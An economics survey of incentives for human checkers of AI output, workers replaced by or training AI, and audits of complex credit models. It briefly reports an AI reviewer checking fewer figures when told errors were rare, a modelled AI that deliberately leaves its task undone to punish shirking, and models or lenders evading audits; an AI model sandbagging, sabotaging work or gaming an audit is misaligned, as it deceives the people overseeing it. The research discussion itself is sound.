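| Error rate | Loss per contract without checking (dollars) | Pay per contract for full care (dollars) | Cheaper option |
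|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | Full care |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | Full care |
| 3% | 30 | 33 | No checking |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | No checking |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | No checking |

A firm in this position would rather have a program that is wrong 10% of the time than one that is wrong 3%, because the first costs it 10 dollars per contract and the second costs 30. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, lists three responses that can be rational even when a human and an AI together would do the best work. The firm can delay adopting the better AI, use it without oversight, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The table overstates the appeal of the last option because it leaves out the cost of repairing the errors the checker finds, and a program that makes more errors needs more repairs.

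Bastani and Cachon prefer AI that fails predictably. Suppose 1% of drafts are wrong, but all the errors occur in contracts with unusual terms, which anyone can recognise and which make up a tenth of all contracts. The error rate among these is 10%, so a reward of $5 per correct contract is enough to get the checker to take half care with them, and the checker can ignore the rest. The firm catches as many errors as before but pays about $0.48 per contract, averaged over all contracts, instead of $49.75.

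Making inspection easier helps less in this model. Cachon recommends it in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, which suggests better review screens and AI tools that help people audit other AI output. If such a tool halved the cost of effort, the reward needed at $p = 0.01$ would fall from 50 dollars to 25. If the error rate then halved to 0.005, the reward would return to 50 dollars.

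### Fines and bounties

The high cost of rewarding accuracy depends on limited liability. If the firm could fine the checker 50 dollars for each missed error at $p = 0.01$, it could replace the reward with a wage of 37.5 cents per contract. The checker would still choose $e = 0.5$ and would expect to pay 25 cents per contract in fines. The firm's net cost would be the remaining 12.5 cents, which just covers the checker's effort. The firm could also recover the rent by charging the checker an upfront fee for the job. But the fine for one missed error would equal the wages from 133 contracts, which few clerks could afford.

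The firm also has the program's draft, which the theorems leave out, so it can see whether the checker changed it and pay a bounty for each change that proves right. At $p = 0.01$, a bounty of 50 dollars gives the checker the same incentive as 50 dollars for every correct contract. The firm pays the bounty only when the checker catches an error, so the expected cost is 25 cents per contract. This expected cost is the same at any error rate, although the bounty rises to 500 dollars at $p = 0.001$.

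Paying a bounty for corrections works only if someone can confirm them. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, describes a restaurant owner, Ann, who is too busy to count the money in the till and hires Bob to compare it with the bills each night. If she pays Bob extra for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting that there is none, he will make that report without counting. A fixed wage removes his reason to lie but doesn't give him a reason to count.

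### Planting errors

In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he does not. Bob cannot know which answer will earn his wage unless he counts. Airport security agencies test inspectors similarly, by superimposing pictures of bombs on the screen or smuggling weapons through. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes in images whose quality is already known.

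Yin and colleagues apply this idea to AI. The firm puts known errors into a share $\rho$ of the drafts and pays a bonus $B$ for each one the checker corrects. The checker cannot tell these drafts from the others, so effort brings in $\rho B$ at the margin, whatever the program's own error rate:

$$e = \rho B$$

If 5% of drafts contain planted errors and the bonus is 10 dollars, the checker's effort is 0.5. The checker earns the bonus on half of the planted errors, so the expected cost is $0.05 \times 10 \times 0.5$, or 25 cents per contract.

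| Program's error rate | Pay per contract if the firm rewards accuracy (dollars) | Bounty for a confirmed correction (dollars) | Bonus for a planted error (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.75 | 5 | 10 |
| 1% | 49.75 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 499.75 | 500 | 10 |

The bounty and the bonus both cost 25 cents per contract on average if the checker is risk-neutral. But the firm already knows where the planted errors are, so it doesn't have to pay anyone to confirm them. Planting errors also makes the checker's pay less dependent on rare, large payments. If the checker's utility from a payment is its square root, a bounty that motivates half care at $p = 0.01$ costs 12.50 dollars per contract on average. The bonus costs 2.50 dollars if errors are planted in 5% of drafts and 1.25 dollars if they are planted in 10%. Planting more errors makes the bonus cheaper, but the checker then spends more time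 on contracts that nobody needs.

The scheme needs a safeguard if there are only two possible answers. Suppose the program labels each contract valid or invalid. A checker who reverses every label without reading anything would collect the bonus on all the planted errors, worth 50 cents per contract, whereas honest checking is worth 12.5 cents after the cost of effort. Yin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a checker who finds no error accepts the AI's answer. Rahman's contract prevents it by also paying Bob for correctly reporting that nothing is missing. The firm could do the same by including another 5% of labels that it knows are right and paying at least 7.50 dollars for each one the checker leaves alone. At 7.50 dollars, expected pay would rise to 62.5 cents per contract, still independent of $p$.

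Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey and protein data. The method combines planted errors with a rule for choosing which cases to send to people. It reached a given statistical precision with about 80% less money on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. The workers were simulated and the formula set their effort, so the tests do not show how real people would respond to planted errors.

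### Whether checkers can spot the planted errors

A checker who could recognise every planted error at a glance would correct those and ignore everything else. If the checker can't always recognise them, effort on an ordinary draft depends on how likely the checker thinks the draft is to be a test. A checker who thinks this chance is 4% instead of 5% chooses an effort of 0.4 instead of 0.5.

Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the program's past mistakes, since these look exactly like its other mistakes. The firm can also alter correct drafts, which is easier on a large scale but may leave traces of the editing.

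Airports have faced this problem for years, because many of them project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto the X-rays of passengers' belongings. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of these images. Adjusted for how the images were sampled, 34% appeared to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the item was among loose objects in a tray and 8% when it was inside a bag.

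If the contract checker recognised 34% of planted errors immediately, only 3.4% of the drafts that looked ordinary would be tests, so effort on those drafts would fall from 0.5 to 0.34. The firm's spending would rise slightly, to 28 cents per contract, because it would pay bonuses for errors that took no care to find. Effort would be 0.46 if the checker recognised 8% of planted errors, and 0.18 if the checker recognised 65%.

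These figures may overstate the problem at airports, because the screeners were looking for flaws and judged only 14% of the images to be artificial in general. Still, if some of the airport's screeners notice the flaws rather than the weapons, its average detection rate of 88% for projected items may make them seem more vigilant than they are.

Planted errors can also help in a way unrelated to pay, by making errors less rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people miss a larger share of targets when only 2% of images contain one than when half do. When targets are rare, they look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there.

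The size of a planted error matters too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed ratings of teaching videos by a panel of three language models. They caught 29% of planted two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A careful checker may reasonably accept a small error, while even a careless one may notice a large error. Overall, the experts caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. If contract checkers performed like this and 1% of drafts were wrong, only about 4% of their objections would be justified. A firm that rewards catches therefore also has to monitor false alarms.

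Another AI can do the checking without a bonus, but how much it checks can still depend on the error rate it expects. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewing AI-written financial briefs. The model looked up about seven fewer figures per draft when the instructions put the error rate at 3% although it was really 30%.

### When passable work becomes easy

As the program improves, a firm can also redesign the checker's job so that it no longer requires care. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) studies this choice for workers who use AI in their own work.

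In their model, careful work costs the worker $c_H$ and always succeeds. Passable work costs $c_L$, which is less, and succeeds with probability $q$. As with the manager in Myerson's example, the firm can only pay an amount $w$ for success, so the worker is careful only if $w - c_H \ge qw - c_L$, which gives

$$w \ge \frac{c_H-c_L}{1-q}$$

The participation constraint also requires a wage of at least $c_H$ plus the worker's outside option. For passable work, the firm only has to pay $c_L$ plus the outside option.

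Fahn and colleagues assume that AI reduces the effort needed for passable work ($c_L$) by more than the effort needed for careful work ($c_H$). The gap $c_H - c_L$ then widens, so the pay needed to motivate careful work rises even though both kinds of work have become easier.

For example, suppose a success is worth 50 to the firm and passable work succeeds 80% of the time. Before AI, careful work costs the worker 10 and passable work costs 5, so the firm must pay a wage of $5/0.2 = 25$ to get careful work. AI lowers these costs to 9 and 3, which raises the necessary wage to $6/0.2 = 30$.

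Suppose the worker's outside option is worth 14. Before AI, the firm pays 25 for careful work and earns 25, more than the 21 it would earn from passable work. The worker gets $25 - 10 = 15$. After AI, careful work would earn the firm only 20, so it pays a flat wage of 17 for passable work and earns 23, while the worker gets 14. Both are worse off than before. Their combined payoff falls from 40 to 37, although careful work would now raise it to 41.

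| Worker's outside option | Job before AI | Firm's profit before | Worker's payoff before | Job after AI | Firm's profit after | Worker's payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Passable | 27 | 8 | Passable | 29 | 8 |
| 11 | Careful | 25 | 15 | Passable | 26 | 11 |
| 14 | Careful | 25 | 15 | Passable | 23 | 14 |
| 18 | Careful | 22 | 18 | Careful | 20 | 21 |
| 25 | Careful | 15 | 25 | Careful | 16 | 25 |

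A firm that loses from AI may be unable to keep it out. At the old wage of 25, a worker with an outside option of 14 gains by secretly using AI and doing passable work, which brings $0.8 \times 25 - 3 = 17$ instead of 15. Fahn and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which about 40% of firms had bought subscriptions to language models, while employees at more than 90% of firms used personal AI tools for work.

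When the worker's outside option is 11, the firm gains 1 from AI and the worker loses 4. If the worker can block adoption, the firm's gain is too small to compensate them for agreeing. Workers with better outside options keep the careful job, and the worker whose outside option is 18 gains because care now requires a higher wage. Fahn and colleagues therefore argue that unemployment benefits can preserve careful jobs as well as redistribute income. When the model includes a whole labour market, the shift to passable jobs can also reinforce itself. Lower profits from careful jobs lead firms to advertise fewer vacancies, which worsens workers' outside options and makes passable jobs more attractive to firms.

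Better auditing could also save the careful job. In the case where both sides lose, suppose the firm can test the work so that careless work earns the wage only 70% of the time instead of 80%. A wage of 20 is then enough to induce care, but the firm has to pay 23 to keep the worker. It earns 27 before the cost of the audit, and would pay up to 4 for the audit. The worker gets 14, the same as in the passable job, because the audit removes the rent.

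The assumption about costs is open to question. Fahn and colleagues support it with studies in which AI helped weaker workers most, but comparing workers does not show how much harder careful work is than passable work for the same person. An AI that mainly helps people verify their work could narrow that gap. If it lowered the cost of careful work from 10 to 6 and of passable work from 5 to 3, a wage of only 15 would be enough to motivate care. If the worker's outside option were 14, the firm would pay 20 to retain the worker, keep the careful job and raise its profit from 25 to 30.

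## Incentives for workers who may be replaced

A firm that replaces a worker with an AI no longer has to motivate that worker, but it may have to pay the worker's colleagues more. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) shows how this happens in a team whose members act one after another. Each worker sees whether the person just before them did their part. The firm sees only whether the whole project succeeds, so it pays each worker a set amount for success and nothing for failure.

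In the model, each worker's effort raises the chance of success by more when the others also work. Someone who sees that the previous worker shirked therefore has less reason to work, and at the right pay will shirk too. Each worker knows that if they shirk, everyone after them will as well. Eyal Winter showed in 2010 that a firm can use this threat to keep pay low.

### How an AI breaks the chain

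In a constructed example, three workers each face an effort cost of 1. The project succeeds with probability 0.1 if nobody works, 0.2 if one person does, 0.4 if two do and 0.8 if all three do. If the first worker shirks, the other two follow, and the chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.1. The first worker's pay for success, $w$, must therefore satisfy $0.8w - 1 \ge 0.1w$, so it must be at least 1.43. If the middle worker shirks, only the last one follows, so the chance falls to 0.2 and the minimum pay is 1.67. If the last worker shirks, nobody follows, so the chance falls to 0.4 and the minimum pay is 2.50. The firm's total expected pay is 4.48, of which 3 covers the workers' effort and 1.48 is rent.

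Now suppose the firm replaces the middle worker with an AI that always completes its task and costs 1 to run, the same as a worker's effort. If the first worker shirks, the AI does its part anyway, and the last worker sees finished work and carries on. The chance of success falls only to 0.4, so the first worker now needs 2.50, and the bill rises to 5.00. Replacing the first or last worker instead keeps the two remaining workers next to each other, and the bill falls to 4.33.

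| Whom the firm replaces | First worker's pay | Middle worker's pay | Last worker's pay | Expected bill, including the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.43 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 4.48 |
| The middle worker | 2.50 | – | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| The first worker | – | 1.67 | 2.50 | 4.33 |
| The last worker | 1.67 | 2.50 | – | 4.33 |
| The first (45%) or the last (55%), drawn in secret | 1.67 | 2.04 | 2.50 | 4.27 |

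A firm that looked only at wages would replace the last worker, who costs 2.00 on average, and expect to save 1.00. It would save only 0.14, because the other two workers would need higher pay.

### Replacing workers at random

The cheapest policy in the table is a lottery. The firm announces the odds but not the result, so the middle worker does not know whether the AI comes before or after them. If workers could see the result, the middle worker's pay would be 1.67 or 2.50 depending on the draw, or 2.13 on average. When the result is hidden, the middle worker needs only 2.04. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a firm could run the lottery by assigning the AI to different positions on different projects or shifts.

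With three workers, the best policy is provably always random and never replaces the middle worker. The last worker is at least as likely to be replaced as the first. Pay for success rises for the first and middle workers and stays the same for the last, so the gap between the highest and lowest pay narrows, here from 1.07 to 0.83.

Pay gaps shrink, but the last worker is worse off. They now take part in only 45% of projects, and their expected payoff after effort falls from 1.00 to 0.45. The middle worker's payoff rises from 0.33 to 0.63. The first worker's payoff rises slightly in this example, from 0.14 to 0.18, but can fall in others.

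The firm should leave the AI idle on some projects exactly when $p_1^2 > p_0p_3$, where $p_k$ is the chance of success when $k$ people work. The example does not meet this condition, but it would if the chance of success with nobody working were 0.02 instead of 0.1. Using the AI on every project would then make shirking much less damaging, because at least one task would always get done. The firm would do best to use the AI on about 60% of projects, though using it on all of them would raise the bill by only 0.01.

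Giving the AI part of a worker's job does not help either. If the AI takes over half of the first worker's tasks, the worker's effort cost halves, but so does the damage from shirking. The worker therefore needs the same total pay as before, and the firm also pays 0.50 for the AI.

All of this assumes that AI is scarce and that people differ only in their position. A firm with an AI for every position would replace the whole team and pay 3.00. A middle worker who is less skilled or more expensive than the others might also lose some work to the AI.

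### An AI that sometimes shirks

The AI breaks the chain because it works even if the previous worker shirked. Cheng and colleagues consider an AI that instead leaves its task undone in that case. The firm would then always replace the last worker. The other two would need only their original pay of 1.43 and 1.67, and the bill would fall to 3.48. Nobody shirks at that pay, so the AI always does its task.

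Sabotaging the project works only if the AI can detect shirking. But then the AI could also report the shirking to the firm, which could pay for effort directly and would not need the sabotage.

### If workers know whom the firm replaced

The lottery's advantage depends on secrecy. If workers see the result before the firm sets their pay, the lottery costs 4.33, the same as always replacing the first or always replacing the last. The firm also loses its reason to leave the AI idle, provided the project has some chance of success when nobody works. The results on pay change too, because neither of the other workers needs a raise when everyone can see that the AI has taken the first position. The advice not to separate the remaining people and the case for an AI that responds to shirking both still hold.

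Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which people recognised AI members of their group only 31% of the time and mistook human members for AI 28% of the time. But secrecy may be harder to maintain among colleagues who can ask each other who did the work. In the example, secrecy saves the firm only 0.07 per project.

### Teaching the replacement

Cheng and colleagues take the AI's abilities as given, but a workplace AI often learns from the people it could replace. This can produce a ratchet effect, in which people who reveal what they can do get worse terms later. For example, a factory manager who exceeds this year's target may get a higher one next year, and so has a reason to hold back.

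Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, model the problem over two periods. A worker's full knowledge would produce $\theta$ per period. In the first period the worker reveals an amount $k$, and hiding the rest costs them $h(k)$, for instance because they have to avoid monitored channels. The firm trains an AI on what it has recorded, and in the second period the AI could produce $A(k)$ without the worker. The worker then receives a share $\gamma$ of what they add beyond that. If $\psi$ is the weight the worker puts on the second period, full sharing is best for them when, for every smaller amount $k$,

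$$h(k) \ge \psi\gamma\,[A(\theta)-A(k)]$$

The left side of the inequality is the cost of hiding knowledge, and the right side is the later pay that hiding it protects. The inequality takes this form as long as the AI remains less productive than the worker.

Suppose an insurance claims handler produces 100 a year and is paid half of what they add beyond what an AI could produce alone. Without an AI, they earn 50. If they reveal everything they know this year, an AI trained on it could produce 60, so next year they would add only 40 and earn 20. If they reveal only half, the AI could produce 30 and they would earn 35. A handler who values both years equally will therefore hide half of what they know unless hiding it costs them at least 15, the difference in next year's pay.

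The firm keeps the handler in both cases because they still produce more than the AI. The AI lowers their pay even though it processes no claims.

The firm cannot easily buy the missing knowledge, because it does not know what the handler knows and cannot commit to next year's pay. Cullen and colleagues show that the firm and its workers can both end up worse off than without AI. In their extreme case, workers lose nothing by hiding knowledge, so they contribute nothing in the first period and the AI learns nothing. The firm would then gain from a binding promise not to train on its workers' data. Real workers can rarely hide everything they know without their work visibly suffering.

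### Why workers cannot hold out alone

Workers gain less protection from hiding what they know if colleagues have already revealed the same knowledge. If the AI can copy another handler who knows as much, it will produce 60 whatever the first handler does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same problem among experts worldwide. They would gain as a group by withholding their know-how, but each does better by selling it while the price is still high.

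Giving each worker ownership of their data doesn't solve this. Suppose three handlers know the same things and each can forbid the firm to use their records. The firm can do without any one set of records, so none of them can charge for theirs, and each still earns 20 in the second year. If they bargain together, the firm has neither workers nor data unless it reaches an agreement with them, so they can again earn 50 each. In the model of Cullen and colleagues, collective ownership also leads workers to share everything. The model leaves out disputes within the group, which could be serious if a few experts supplied most of the valuable knowledge.

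Individual ownership was nevertheless the most popular of three policies that Cullen and colleagues described to workers, with about 70% in favour.

Both kinds of ownership also assume that the firm can stop using the data if talks fail. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, explain why this is difficult. When a support worker corrects an AI's answer, the firm may store the correction, turn it into an example answer, use it to fine-tune the AI and then build a successor from the fine-tuned version. The firm can delete a stored document, but current methods cannot reliably remove one worker's contribution from a trained model. Workers who want to bargain over their knowledge therefore need to do so before the firm trains a model on it.

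### Do people withhold what they know?

Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,039 American workers in early 2025. They showed one group a video explaining that records of people's work can train AI, and the other a similar video that did not mention this. An index of unwillingness to share knowledge with an employer was 35% higher in the first group. Plans to work more slowly or avoid monitoring increased less, and that increase could have been due to chance. The survey measured stated intentions rather than behavior.

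*The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a later experiment with 971 people and real money. Among those who learned about AI training, 41% refused a $10 bonus for letting an AI learn from their past survey answers, compared with 25% of the others. This is better evidence that awareness changes behaviour, although most people care much less about their survey answers than about the skills that earn their salary.

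The 2025 survey also asked what people would charge for a long follow-up survey meant to train an AI. Those who had seen the video about training data asked for $13 more than the others. Among people reminded that the buyer could use someone else's data instead, the difference was $4. The estimates are imprecise, but they fit the theory that competition between sellers holds down the price of data.

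Some of workers' reluctance to share what they know is specific to AI. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 61 professionals complete simulated tasks, such as handling an employee's complaint about a manager, and then decide whether their employer could reuse their work and the knowledge extracted from it. Participants were less likely to agree if an AI would use the material than if other professionals would. Those asked about AI worried more about losing control and being replaced, while those asked about people thought more about helping others. The sample was small and nobody's job was at stake.

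In April 2026 Meta announced that it would record employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI agents. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme, and that Meta then allowed pauses of up to 30 minutes and requests for exemptions. Later in June, the company paused the programme after employees' data became visible across the company (TechSpot, *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible*, 2026). The petition shows that workers can object collectively, but they may have been protecting their privacy as much as their future pay.

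### When training an AI raises the worker's pay

Workers may also gain from teaching an AI that helps them. Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, study a worker who can train an "AI twin" to imitate their work. The project succeeds with probability $\pi_1$ if the worker puts in effort alongside the twin and $\pi_0$ if the twin works alone. If effort costs $c$, the worker's rent is

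$$\frac{\pi_0}{\pi_1-\pi_0}\,c$$

Suppose effort costs 10, and the chance of success is 0.8 with effort and 0.4 without it. The worker's rent is then 10. If training the twin raises these chances to 0.9 and 0.45 and cuts the cost of effort to 8, the rent falls to 8. The worker would therefore rather not train the twin, even though training makes the job easier and success more likely.

If the chances instead rise to 0.85 and 0.6, the rent jumps to 19.2. Because the twin now does so well alone, a success is weak evidence that the worker tried, and the firm must pay more to motivate effort. Fahn and colleagues found a similar effect when AI made passable work easier to produce.

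The firm can also dismiss the worker and use the twin alone. If success is worth 200 to the firm, it earns 143 after pay by keeping the worker and 120 by using the twin alone. If success is worth 100, it earns 58 with the worker and 60 with the twin alone, so the worker loses the job and the whole rent. A worker who looks ahead will stop training the twin before the firm would earn more without the worker, but a short-sighted one will train it as much as possible because it makes this year's work easier. The worker is safer if the twin needs regular new input, as it would if products or customers kept changing.

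### Apprentices and the price of learning

Experts had to decide how quickly to train their successors long before AI. A firm that teaches someone general skills risks losing them to a competitor, and most trainees cannot afford to pay for training, so they do routine work in exchange. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of law firms that bill clients $400–600 an hour for contract review by first-year lawyers. When AI does such work, trainees have less to offer in return for their training.

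Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, find that AI's effect on training depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above $e$, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable for the expert who provides it as it was before AI. Below that, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can end it.

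A simplified calculation shows where $e$ comes from. Suppose an expert trains an unpaid novice for $T$ years, after which the novice will produce $Y$ a year. The novice could leave at any time and earn what they can already produce. To keep them, the expert must teach slowly enough that finishing the training is always worth the wait. At interest rate $r$, the most the novice can be able to produce $t$ years into the training is $Ye^{-r(T-t)}$. The expert keeps this output, and its present value over the whole training is

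$$\int_0^T e^{-rt}\,Ye^{-r(T-t)}\,dt = YTe^{-rT}$$

The value of training to the expert is largest when training lasts $T = 1/r$ and the novice starts out producing $Y/e$. With an interest rate of 20% and $Y = 100$, training lasts five years, the novice's output starts at 37, and the training is worth 184 to the expert.

Suppose AI can replace anyone who produces less than 50. The expert has to teach the novice enough to produce 50 immediately and can charge only for the rest of the training. Training shrinks to three and a half years and is worth 173. If AI can replace anyone who produces less than 90, training lasts about six months and is worth 47. But AI may also make experts more productive. If it raises their output to 150 while the threshold is 50, the ratio of output to threshold is 3, training lasts five years again and its value rises to 276. Rayo describes this to Kellogg Insight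 (2026) as a race between an effect that shrinks the expert's profit and one that increases it.

Less training can also harm people outside the firm. In the growth model of *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), novices work beside an expert to learn skills that nobody can write down, and later teach them to others. If the expert automates entry-level work, novices no longer learn these skills from the expert or pass them on.

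### When the threat of replacement motivates effort

Apprentices accept years of low pay because they expect to earn more later. Similarly, many other workers are careful because they would lose a good job if caught shirking. The threat of replacement by AI can strengthen this motive if the firm replaces only people who shirk. If careful workers also expect to lose their jobs, they have less to lose by shirking. The lottery in the team example cannot motivate anyone directly, because the odds of replacement don't depend on how people work.

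Let $g$ be what a worker saves by shirking for a year, $q$ the chance that the firm catches and dismisses them, and $R$ the yearly rent from the job. Next year counts $\delta$ times as much as this year, and $s$ is the chance that the firm keeps a careful worker for another year. The worker will be careful if

$$q\,\frac{\delta s}{1-\delta s}\,R \ge g$$

With $g = 2$, $q = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.9$, a worker whose job is otherwise safe needs a rent of 0.44 a year to work carefully. If AI has a 20% chance of replacing them each year however well they work, they need 1.56. The firm has to pay more for careful work because the job is less likely to last.

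An AI can also make a firm's threat to dismiss shirkers believable when it wasn't before. Suppose a careful worker produces 10 a year and a shirking one 5, the wage is 2.44 (the effort cost plus the rent of 0.44), and no other worker is available. Without an AI, the firm would rather keep a shirker, who still earns it 2.56, than leave the job unfilled. If an AI would earn the firm more than 2.56, dismissing the shirker becomes worthwhile. But if it would earn more than 7.56, the firm would replace even a careful worker, so the threat motivates effort only when the AI's earnings fall between these two amounts.

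Workers who expect the AI to pass the upper limit soon already see little future in the job. If the firm raises the rent to 1.56 to keep them careful, a careful worker earns the firm only 6.44, so the AI becomes the better choice sooner. The firm could instead promise to pay careful workers who lose their jobs to AI, as long as workers can trust it to do so.

Workers can also try to keep a task by learning new skills or redesigning it. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models this for a firm that gives each task to the worker or the AI, whichever costs less after allowing for risk. Trying makes sense only if it can close the cost gap, so a worker who costs 10 more than the AI and can save at most 5 has no reason to try.

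A worker who trains the AI can also slow it down by teaching it less. In the claims example, the handler who hid half of what they knew kept the AI's output at 30 instead of 60. The threat of replacement can therefore make people both more careful with work the firm can check and less willing to explain how they do it.

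## Algorithms that serve someone else's aims

A firm that replaces a biased manager with a program no longer has to worry about the manager's aims, but the program's builder may want something different from the firm. Training may also have given the program aims that nobody intended. The builder responds to payments and fines, but the program may not, so the two conflicts need different remedies.

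### Regulating a model too complex to read

A regulator can't check a credit-scoring model with hundreds of inputs as easily as a firm can check whether a manager exceeded a hiring cap. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies a regulator (the principal) who lets a lender (the agent) build such a model. The regulator sees only a simplified account of the model, which computer scientists call an explanation.

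In the main case, the explanation is a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few variables, which shows how much the predictions rise or fall with each variable. The regulator sets the coefficients that this regression must have, and the lender may use any model that meets the requirement. The permitted models form a delegation set, defined by the part of the model that the regulator can see.

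If both sides dislike squared errors, the lender's best response is

$$\hat f(x) = x_S'\beta^P + r^A(x)$$

where $x_S$ are the variables in the explanation, $\beta^P$ are the coefficients the regulator chose, and $r^A(x)$ is the part of the lender's favourite model that those variables do not explain. The regulator gets what it wants on the audited part, and the lender does as it likes with the rest.

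The regulator could instead require a model simple enough to read in full, with only a few variables. That gives the regulator complete control but discards whatever the other variables reveal about borrowers.

Suppose half of all applicants have defaulted before, and 30% have a credit line secured on their home, independently of past defaults. The lender and its regulator agree that a past default should lower the predicted chance of repayment by 30 percentage points. The lender's model raises the prediction by 10 points for people with a credit line, because they repay more often in normal times. The table shows the regulator's loss, which is the average squared distance, in percentage points, from its ideal model. In one case, the regulator fears a recession and wants a credit line to lower the prediction by 10 points. In the other, it nearly agrees with the lender and wants a credit line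 to raise the prediction by 8 points.

| Rule | Loss if the regulator wants −10 | Loss if the regulator wants +8 |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 84 | 0.8 |
| Simple model that uses only past defaults | 21 | 13.4 |
| Complex model, audit of past defaults | 84 | 0.8 |
| Complex model, audit of credit lines | 0 | 0 |

If the regulator wants −10, ignoring credit lines is better than letting the lender count them in the wrong direction. If it wants +8, its loss from the simple model, which ignores them, is 16 times its loss from the disagreement with the lender.

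Blattner and colleagues prove the general rule. Let $f^A$ and $f^P$ be the models that the lender and the regulator would each like best. Allowing a complex model with an audit of variables $S_1$ is better for the regulator than requiring a simple model with variables $S_2$ exactly when

$$\min_\beta E\left[(f^A - f^P - x_{S_1}'\beta)^2\right] < \min_\beta E\left[(f^P - x_{S_2}'\beta)^2\right]$$

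A simple model is worth requiring only if the part of the disagreement that the audit misses is larger than the part of the regulator's own ideal that a simple model cannot express. For that to hold, the disagreement must be large or hard to audit, or the loss from simplifying must be small.

### Aiming the audit at the disagreement

Blattner and colleagues show that the best audit uses the variables that best explain the difference $f^A - f^P$. Most explanation tools instead select the variables that best explain the model's behaviour. In the example these are past defaults, which account for about ten times as much of the variation in the lender's predictions as credit lines do. Auditing past defaults achieves nothing, however, because nobody disagrees about them.

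The same method works when the regulator objects to a gap in average scores between groups. Suppose it counts each unit of the gap as a loss of $\lambda$. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that someone with credit file $x$ belongs to the majority, and let $\bar g$ be the majority's share of applicants. The regulator's ideal model is then

$$f^P(x) = f^A(x) - \frac{\lambda}{2\bar g(1-\bar g)}\,\bigl(g(x)-\bar g\bigr)$$

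With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a majority share of 80%, the regulator would lower the score by 3 points for a file with a 90% chance of belonging to a majority applicant and raise it by 9 points for a file with a 50% chance. The audit should therefore cover the variables that best predict group membership, even if they predict repayment poorly.

Some conflicts between an algorithm's vendor and its user do not call for an audit. Suppose a hospital buys a model that predicts a disease, and the vendor trained it on a different mix of patients. Among patients with high blood pressure, the risk is 30% for those with a heart condition and 10% for the others. A flexible model with enough data learns both figures, which are also correct for the hospital's patients. A simple model that uses only blood pressure has to average them. If 20% of the vendor's patients with high blood pressure have a heart condition,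 the simple model predicts 14%, but if 60% of the hospital's do, the correct average for the hospital is 22%. Requiring a simple model therefore creates a conflict that would not exist with a flexible one.

### What the credit data show

Blattner and colleagues tried these rules on about 300,000 credit files of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's model predicted repayment over the next two years from 518 variables, and each audit covered five of them. The regulator wanted accurate scores and a small gap between minority and other applicants. To turn scores into decisions, the researchers assumed the lender approves anyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%.

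| Model | Mean squared prediction error | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's choice, no restriction | 0.0934 | 4.55 |
| Simple model chosen by the regulator | 0.1142 | 1.00 |
| Complex model, general audit | 0.1025 | 0.87 |
| Complex model, audit aimed at the gap | 0.1031 | 0.04 |

The targeted audit nearly closed the gap in approvals, and the audited model still predicted better than the simple one. Requiring the simple model was slightly worse than having no restriction, by the regulator's own measure.

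A second test supports complex models but gives less reason to target the audit. In this test, the regulator cared only about accuracy in a recession. Blattner and colleagues assumed that 50,000 people whose card applications had recently failed would all default in a recession and all repay otherwise. In the recession, the error was 0.175 with the regulator's simple model, 0.156 with a general audit and slightly lower with a targeted audit.

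The lender's response to each audit was calculated, not observed in a real lender. The modeled lender creates a gap between groups only as a by-product of predicting well. A lender that wanted the gap could partly rebuild it from variables outside the audit. The regulator also has to know where the disagreement lies, and the calculations assume it knows as much about borrowers as the lender does.

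A regulator could instead fine lenders after their loans default. Blattner and colleagues expect such fines to help, but the fines come late, and a default may be due to bad luck rather than a flawed model.

### Buying a classifier by its test score

A client who buys a model also has to tell poor work from bad luck. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) considers a hospital that pays a provider to train a classifier, a program that sorts patients by whether they need admission. Training examples cost money to collect and label, and the hospital cannot see how many the provider used. It can only test the finished classifier on its own cases and pay according to the score.

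Suppose the provider already has a classifier that is right 80% of the time, and \$4,000 of extra data would raise this to 90%. The hospital tests it on ten cases. A score of nine or ten is more likely with the extra data, and a score of eight or less is more likely without it. The provider scores at least nine with probability 0.736 after buying the data and 0.376 otherwise. A prize $B$ for scoring at least nine makes the data worth buying if

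$$(0.736-0.376)\,B \ge 4000$$

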